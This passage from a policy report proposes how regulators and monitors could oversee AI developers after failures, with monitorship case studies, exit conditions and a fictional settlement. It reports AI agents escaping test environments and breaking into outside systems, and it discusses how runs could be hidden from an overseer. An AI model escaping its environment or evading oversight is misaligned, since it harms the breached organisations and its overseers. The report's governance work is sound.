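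### Do monitors reduce repeat offences?

Repeat offending is common enough to be a concern. In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that 10 to 20 per cent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before.

In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023), Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy studied companies that had settled with American prosecutors, some with a monitor and some without. They found roughly a fifth fewer violations while a monitor was in place, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left. Employees may have behaved better because someone was watching, while the company's habits never changed. The monitors may also have left too early, since these agreements usually end on a set date.

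Such results need caution because nobody has assigned monitors to companies at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. Prosecutors tend to require monitors where controls are weakest, and these companies might have offended more often anyway, so a simple comparison would make monitors look worse than they are. Monitors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, which raises the count. If the companies with monitors were under more pressure from regulators and shareholders to improve, however, the comparison could make monitors look better than they are.

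Secrecy makes this harder to study. Researchers can count later penalties but can rarely read what a monitor found, as the long fight over HSBC's report showed. In 2009 GAO reported that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements with companies were working. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez has since argued for public reporting of how monitorships turn out. Researchers could learn a lot from even one page on each monitorship, listing the required changes and which were still in place two years later.

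### Cost, disruption and overseers who stay too long

Monitors are expensive and draw on a company's other resources, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) points out. In 2013, for example, a federal judge who had found that Apple conspired to raise e-book prices appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with competition law. Apple objected strongly to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives and directors. An appeal court let him continue within stated limits. After two years, the Justice Department recommended ending the monitoring because Apple's compliance programme had improved, though it said Apple had never really cooperated with him.

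A regulator can control the cost by approving a budget and a work plan before the overseer starts. In May 2025 the Justice Department adopted rules capping monitors' hourly rates and told prosecutors to weigh the expected benefit against the cost. Disruption is harder to avoid, because a surprise drill is useful only if it interrupts people. But the overseer can take most of its evidence from existing logs, and several assessors can share one interview so that engineers don't have to repeat the same explanation.

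An overseer who bills by the month can also gain by finding new faults. Millstone's arrangement guarded mainly against leniency. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the plant's owner for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not judge the company too favorably in the hope of later work. A ban like this could give an overseer more reason to prolong the original job, because it can't move straight on to other work for the company. Little Harbor nevertheless told the NRC that it would support an end to its role.

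The NRC then let the company drop the ban and hire Little Harbor for occasional checks, which some local residents wanted. This was sensible at Millstone, but the next overseer may expect to be hired afterwards too. It would be safer to fix the number and price of any follow-up visits at the start. If the overseer finds a fault outside its mandate, it should tell the regulator, which can decide whether someone else should examine it.

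### Which steps could apply to an AI developer today

The lower steps are easy to arrange by contract, but the upper ones need an authority with power over the developer:

| Consequence | Who could use it today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written response | The FTC, by ordering a special report; the European Commission, by requesting information | Neither has to judge whether the answer is good enough |
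| Published disagreement | Any overseer whose contract allows it | The developer may redact the text |
| Personal certification | The FTC or California, through a settlement or court order | None is in place yet |
| Fine | California's attorney general, through the courts; the European Commission | California's fines are small for a company this size |
| Limit on training runs or internal use | A court, by injunction | Lawsuits are slow, and no American agency has a clear power to do this by itself |
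| Limit on release | A court; the European Commission within the EU | A model can do damage before release |
| Loss of federal contracts | The officials at each agency who can exclude contractors | Agencies may depend on the product |
| Withdrawal from the EU market | The European Commission | The power may not reach models that a developer never releases |

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that poses an imminent danger.

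A limit on training could follow the Wells Fargo model. The developer would keep selling its existing products, but it could not start a training run larger than its biggest so far until the regulator had signed off on the most important repairs. A narrower limit would fit OpenAI better. It could forbid only runs and evaluations in which agents use tools unsupervised, since that was how the July break-in happened. The order would need an exception for supervised tests, because engineers can't show that a new alarm works without running some agents.

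Developers would object that a less careful rival could overtake them in the meantime. Losing ground to JPMorgan gave Wells Fargo part of its reason to finish, but JPMorgan's growth did not endanger the public, and a race between AI companies might. This is a good reason to begin with the narrow limit and widen it only if the developer misses its deadlines.

Exclusion from government contracts deserves more attention because it doesn't require a new law or a court judgment. Federal rules let an agency suspend a contractor during an investigation or bar it from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years. The agency may do this to protect the government but not to punish the company. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP agreed to meet ethics, safety and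 governance requirements for five years and have an independent auditor check its compliance. An agency could seek similar terms from an AI developer if it had evidence that the company was not a responsible supplier.

Exclusion might not cost a developer much directly. OpenAI's June 2025 defence contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which is small beside its commercial business. An administration could also use the power to exclude a company it simply disliked. The agency should therefore state which unfinished repair justifies the exclusion and what would end it.

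### When to stop

The regulator or court should decide when oversight ends, because the developer wants it to end early and the overseer may profit if it continues. Four conditions would make the decision harder to manipulate.

First, someone outside the company has closed every required change, with evidence that the most important ones work.

The developer should then go for some time without a relapse, but quiet months can be misleading. If serious escapes happen at random about once every two months, a developer that has fixed nothing has only about a 5 per cent chance of six quiet months. If they happen about once a year, the chance is about 61 per cent. It is better to define a relapse as a mishandled warning, because warnings are much more frequent than escapes. The period should count only months in which the developer runs the risky kind of training, because otherwise it could pass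 by pausing that work and waiting.

The developer also has to pass a surprise test. The regulator should run it rather than the overseer, because staff may have learned what the overseer usually looks for. The test should take place after the overseer has cut back its visits. Given what Gallo and her colleagues found, a second test a year after the overseer leaves would be worth the money.

Finally, there must be a way to reopen the oversight. At Millstone, Commissioner Nils Diaz asked the NRC's staff for criteria for tougher action if conditions at the plant got worse. A settlement with an AI developer could include such criteria from the start:

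> For two years after oversight ends, the Developer reports to the Regulator within 72 hours if a severe alert goes unanswered for more than 30 minutes, if staff restart a halted run without approval, or if it removes anyone's authority to halt a run. The Regulator may then recall the Overseer for up to 90 days at the Developer's expense, without starting a new case. The Developer does not resume the kind of run involved until the Overseer has reported. If the Overseer finds that an earlier fix has failed, the Regulator may restore full oversight of that fix.

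The developer could challenge a recall in court, but the overseer would start work while the case was pending. A 90-day visit about one failed rule would also cost far less than another full monitorship, so the regulator would be less reluctant to order it.

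## Fitting the arrangement to a private AI company

The overseers at Millstone and Commonwealth Bank did careful work, but their circumstances also helped. The reactors needed permission to restart, the bank's supervisor could make it hold more capital, and neither organisation could move abroad. An AI developer can usually start its next training run without permission, even just after a serious failure. Some of the conditions that AI companies lack are less necessary than they seem, while others have no good substitute yet.

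### A permission that somebody can withhold

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep Millstone's reactors off by withholding its approval, without having to win a lawsuit, whereas no American official has to approve an AI training run. The White House will review a new model up to 30 days before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the administration has not explained how the review works, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

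Other governments may gain the power to withhold market access or permission to train and deploy models. Australia's planned safety duties would apply to all frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia", ministers said in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A committee of British MPs wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Neither plan is law. Australia is also a modest market, and a company that lost access to it could still train models in a Texas data centre.

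In the meantime, the best substitute is a financial restriction that the company accepts in a settlement. A developer could put a sum in escrow, much as Commonwealth Bank had to hold extra capital, and get it back in stages as an outsider confirms that each group of changes is complete. This is weaker than a licence because the company has to agree to it, and it will agree only if the alternative looks worse.

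### Agreed standards

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that AI companies had little consensus on what the standards should be. British MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

This makes developers hard to compare, but that matters less after a failure. The group that checked NASA's return to flight and the reviewer at Commonwealth Bank each used criteria written for the organisation it was reviewing.

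The lack of standards does matter when deciding how much risk is acceptable, for example whether a developer should run a thousand agents unsupervised at all. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists undefined risk thresholds first among ten gaps and argues that the government must set those thresholds. An overseer should leave that question to elected officials and say so in its own report.

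### Enough people who can do the work

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of qualified AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund an analysis of how many audits and auditors exist and how good they are. When Australia announced its plans, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

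Oversight would require relatively few people. Apollo Research assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord had a full-time team of eight, they would need 48 people in total, compared with about 120 for the Columbia investigation alone.

Those 48 people would still be hard to find. They would need relevant experience and no conflict of interest, and several of the best-known organisations are already working inside OpenAI. Developers can also outbid almost any auditor for a good engineer. Demand for auditors should grow too, because the Accord's signatories are all supposed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

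A governance team can recruit more widely than a team that tests models. Someone on the team has to understand the training software, but a former bank examiner or nuclear inspector can find out why the night shift didn't pass on a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their staff, and that an accreditation scheme include endorsements for particular specialties. An endorsement in governance could open the work to experienced investigators who have never trained a model. Building enough teams this way would take perhaps a year or two, so regulators should begin with the developers that have already had a serious failure.

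### A pace that suits yearly review

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and by June 2026 METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. A yearly audit of GPT-5 would have been about a superseded model by the time most people read it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

The best argument for keeping a yearly review of governance is that a company's habits change more slowly than its models. But a governance failure can cause damage quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 14 days after the alert of 27 June. A four-week audit visit at a random time of year would have about a 12 per cent chance of overlapping those two weeks. An auditor who came later could still read the logs, but it would be too late to prevent the break-in.

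Brundage and colleagues propose that software continuously check whatever changes fastest, while auditors periodically examine in depth matters that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would prompt a special review.

For a developer like OpenAI, the most useful continuous check might be a feed from the software that schedules training runs, showing the overseer every halt and restart. With this feed, even an overseer with a small staff would have seen the restart of 7 July the same day and could have asked who approved it, four days before the break-in began.

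In continuous review, the feed shows only what the company's software records, so engineers could hide a risky run by classifying it as something else. An overseer who watches every alert may also become part of the company's alarm system. The feed cannot reveal that an engineer is afraid to annoy a colleague, so someone still has to visit, interview people in private and stay long enough to hear about it.

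### One responsible jurisdiction

A single federal agency licensed Millstone's reactors, which were fixed in place in Connecticut. OpenAI trains its models in the United States, but its agents have caused incidents around the world. The British committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. The same engineers would have to repeat the same interview many times if every affected country sent its own overseer, and would not be interviewed at all if every country waited for another to act.

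The countries could instead rely on one review. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI suggests in its final report that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Aviation regulators have long relied on each other in this way. But after the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly there again. Each country would want a similar right to check the lead review. The network also can't offer access its members don't have, and Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' cooperation.

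### Somebody the company must answer to

APRA supervised Commonwealth Bank before the scandal and still does. American AI developers deal with several officials, but each has other duties and none is permanently responsible for checking whether a developer has repaired its governance. An attorney general may also lose interest after an election.

A settlement can fix some of this by naming one official to receive every report and a court to enforce the terms. A new regulator would be better, because it could keep monitoring a company after a case ends. Both are open to political interference. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that critics accused the Australian government of vetting the AI committee's October letter to the prime minister, and that one senator worried about interference. At least two outside bodies should therefore receive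 the overseer's reports, so that no single body can suppress one unnoticed.

This condition is probably the hardest to do without. Money in escrow can replace a licence, and a detailed plan can replace missing standards, but both depend on someone outside the company deciding whether the work is good enough.

### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test advanced AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms. He wanted the government to supervise the new body, independent experts to staff it and the industry to pay most of the cost, since it would need scarce talent and a lot of computing power.

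OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late that month the plan had lost its government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies still hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

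FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it, so a firm it expels generally has to stop doing that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies cannot make membership legally mandatory by themselves, so a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep training models. Meta might not join at all, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

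Letting this body certify auditors would be risky because the companies would indirectly decide who may audit them, and an auditor who embarrassed a founding member might worry about losing its certificate. Brundage and colleagues would give the government final approval of the standards that their proposed "auditor of auditors" applies. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The founders could, for example, require a testing department that they already have and Cohere can't afford.

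The body could still help auditors compare companies by setting a shared definition of a severe alert, and a shared format for progress reports would make it harder to hide a missed deadline. It should be taken more seriously if its charter gives people from outside the industry most of the votes and lets it publish a finding against OpenAI without OpenAI's agreement. Even with a good charter, it would supply standards and perhaps more auditors, but it would have no power to withhold permission from a company.

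### Australia's proposals

The Australian committee was already examining AI when the Medicare break-in became public in September. On 12 October it wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that the experts would have access to company systems and have to report risks to the government.

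The government announced its own plan on 10 November. Frontier companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law and did not define which companies the plan covers.

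The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, later in November. The report goes further than the government's plan in two ways that matter for governance.

Its embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems *and activities*, and it also recommends auditing. The government mentions only evaluation of models. If Parliament adopts the narrower wording, an evaluator could test an OpenAI model for months without asking why staff waited so long to tell Services Australia about the break-in. The broader wording isn't enough either, as OpenAI's promise of employee-like access showed, so the law should list the records and people an evaluator can reach.

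The committee also wants to stop regulators from imposing penalties based on certain mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they find. This proposal is close to the narrow protection that would help engineers speak to a safety investigator, but it covers companies' mandatory disclosures and might not cover a private interview. The government's announcement did not address the proposal.

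The government's review of the Medicare incident suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which may be just as useful. It would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011, and its first deferred prosecution agreement was based on it. Australian prosecutors might likewise use the new offence to negotiate a settlement that includes a monitor.

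None of this is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government had earlier aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027.

### A design for an invented developer

Larkfield is a fictional AI company in San Francisco with $4 billion in yearly revenue. No charity controls it, so it has no agreement with California like OpenAI's. In March, AI agents in a security test got out of their test environment and copied files from a payroll company and two universities. On-call staff had seen an alert nine days earlier and let the test continue. Larkfield had told customers that such tests ran in complete isolation.

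California's attorney general investigates that claim as a possible deception, and Larkfield settles without admitting anything. The two sides ask San Francisco Superior Court to enter the settlement as a judgment. Larkfield can refuse any clause until the court enters the judgment, after which every clause binds it and a breach risks contempt of court. The last column of this table shows what officials could obtain under current law if Larkfield refused to settle.

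| Clause | What Larkfield accepts | Could current law compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No unsupervised agents with tools until staff can halt any run, then at most 100 at a time until an outsider has shown that the halting rule works | Partly: a judge could order limits if the state won its case |
| Overseer | A monitor with a team of eight, for a single term of three years | Partly: a judge could probably appoint one, though the statute names only a receiver |
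| Appointment | The attorney general lists five teams, Larkfield may strike out two for stated reasons, and the judge draws one by lot | Rests on consent |
| Payment | Each year's fee goes into escrow before the year starts | Rests on consent |
| Access | The access clause and refusal procedure suggested earlier, plus a live feed of halts and restarts | Partly: subpoenas reach documents and testimony, but open searches and drills need consent |
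| Progress reports | A quarterly ledger of every required change | Yes: the FTC could order similar reports |
| Certification | The chief executive signs for each change that Larkfield calls complete | Rests on consent |
| Money at stake | $100 million in escrow, which Larkfield gets back in two halves | Rests on consent |
| Warning victims | Notice within 72 hours of identifying them | Partly: breach laws cover some personal data, but not every break-in |
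| Recall | The overseer can return for up to 90 days during the two years after oversight ends | Rests on consent |

Larkfield's main reasons to sign would be to avoid years of litigation and to reassure its customers. California's penalties are too small to pressure it into signing, so the attorney general may have to make concessions. The attorney general should concede the $100 million first and access and the restriction last, because without those two the overseer could neither find out what happened nor prevent a repeat while it investigated.

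#### The first year

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The restriction starts, Larkfield preserves its records and pays into escrow, and the judge draws the overseer |
| 2–3 | The overseer reads the logs and messages, interviews staff and writes an account of the failure, to which Larkfield may attach objections |
| 4 | Larkfield proposes a remediation plan, separate reviewers comment on its tests of completion, and the attorney general approves it |
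| 5–10 | The overseer checks every severe alert and stages four drills, and the separate reviewers re-read a random fifth of all alerts |
| 11 | The attorney general stages a drill without telling the overseer |
| 12 | The overseer publishes its yearly report, and the attorney general decides whether to lift the cap on agents and return the first $50 million |

At Commonwealth Bank, Promontory applied criteria it had helped to write. To keep the overseer from doing the same, the separate reviewers comment on the plan in month 4. They also check the overseer's own work.

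The budget below rests on rough assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's team | Eight people at $600,000 each, including overheads | $4.8 million |
| Separate reviewers | Part-time work on the plan and the alerts | $0.5 million |
| Drills | Five, with hired security testers | $0.6 million |
| Computing and a secure room | AI tools to help read agents' transcripts | $1.0 million |
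| Referee and legal advice | A few disputes about access | $0.3 million |
| Contingency | About 10 per cent | $0.7 million |
| **Total** | | **$7.9 million** |

This is about 0.2 per cent of Larkfield's revenue. Pay is the least certain item. If the team's three engineers cost twice as much as the others, the total would rise by about $2 million.

#### Reports, triggers and exit

The overseer sends its quarterly report to the attorney general, the judge and Larkfield's directors on the same day. The attorney general also gets a confidential annex, and the public can read a redacted version within 30 days. If agents reach a system abroad, the attorney general may share the relevant findings with that country's AI safety institute. Larkfield's employees can contact the overseer without telling the company.

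Between reports, four events bring the overseer on site within three working days:

- a severe alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes
- an agent reaches an outside system without permission
- staff restart a halted run without written approval
- Larkfield reorganises the on-call team.

Larkfield then has ten working days to explain in writing what happened and what it will change. After a second unapproved restart, unsupervised runs stop again until the attorney general agrees they can resume. Further failures bring the escalating consequences described earlier, including the loss of escrowed money and ultimately contempt proceedings.

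Oversight lasts at least two years and can end once Larkfield has met the four conditions suggested earlier for any developer. The judgment has no end date, so Larkfield can't end oversight by delaying. If it hasn't met the conditions after three years, the judge draws a new overseer, so the first overseer can't extend its own contract.

### Two ways the design could fail

Larkfield's staff could come to depend on the monitor. A nervous responder might phone the monitor before halting an expensive run, and the monitor might give advice to prevent a break-in. Larkfield would pass its drills, but the responder would have nobody to phone after the monitor left. Such dependence may partly explain the relapses that Gallo, Lynch and Tomy found.

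The early sign would be staff halting runs faster when the overseer is in the building than at night or on holidays. The overseer can check for this every month in the alert log. If a gap appears, the overseer's team should refuse to give advice during an alert and make fewer scheduled visits.

The riskiest work could also move out of the overseer's sight. Larkfield might hire a contractor to run its security tests, or describe agents as supervised because an employee glances at a dashboard twice a day. This could happen without anyone intending to evade the judgment, since an engineer with a deadline might choose the route with less paperwork.

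In that case, the runs on the overseer's list would use a shrinking share of Larkfield's computing power while its total bill kept rising. Customer growth could produce the same pattern, so the overseer should compare its list with invoices from contractors and data centres and subtract the computing used to serve customers. If Larkfield can't account for the rest, the overseer should examine the runs that used it before closing any more changes.
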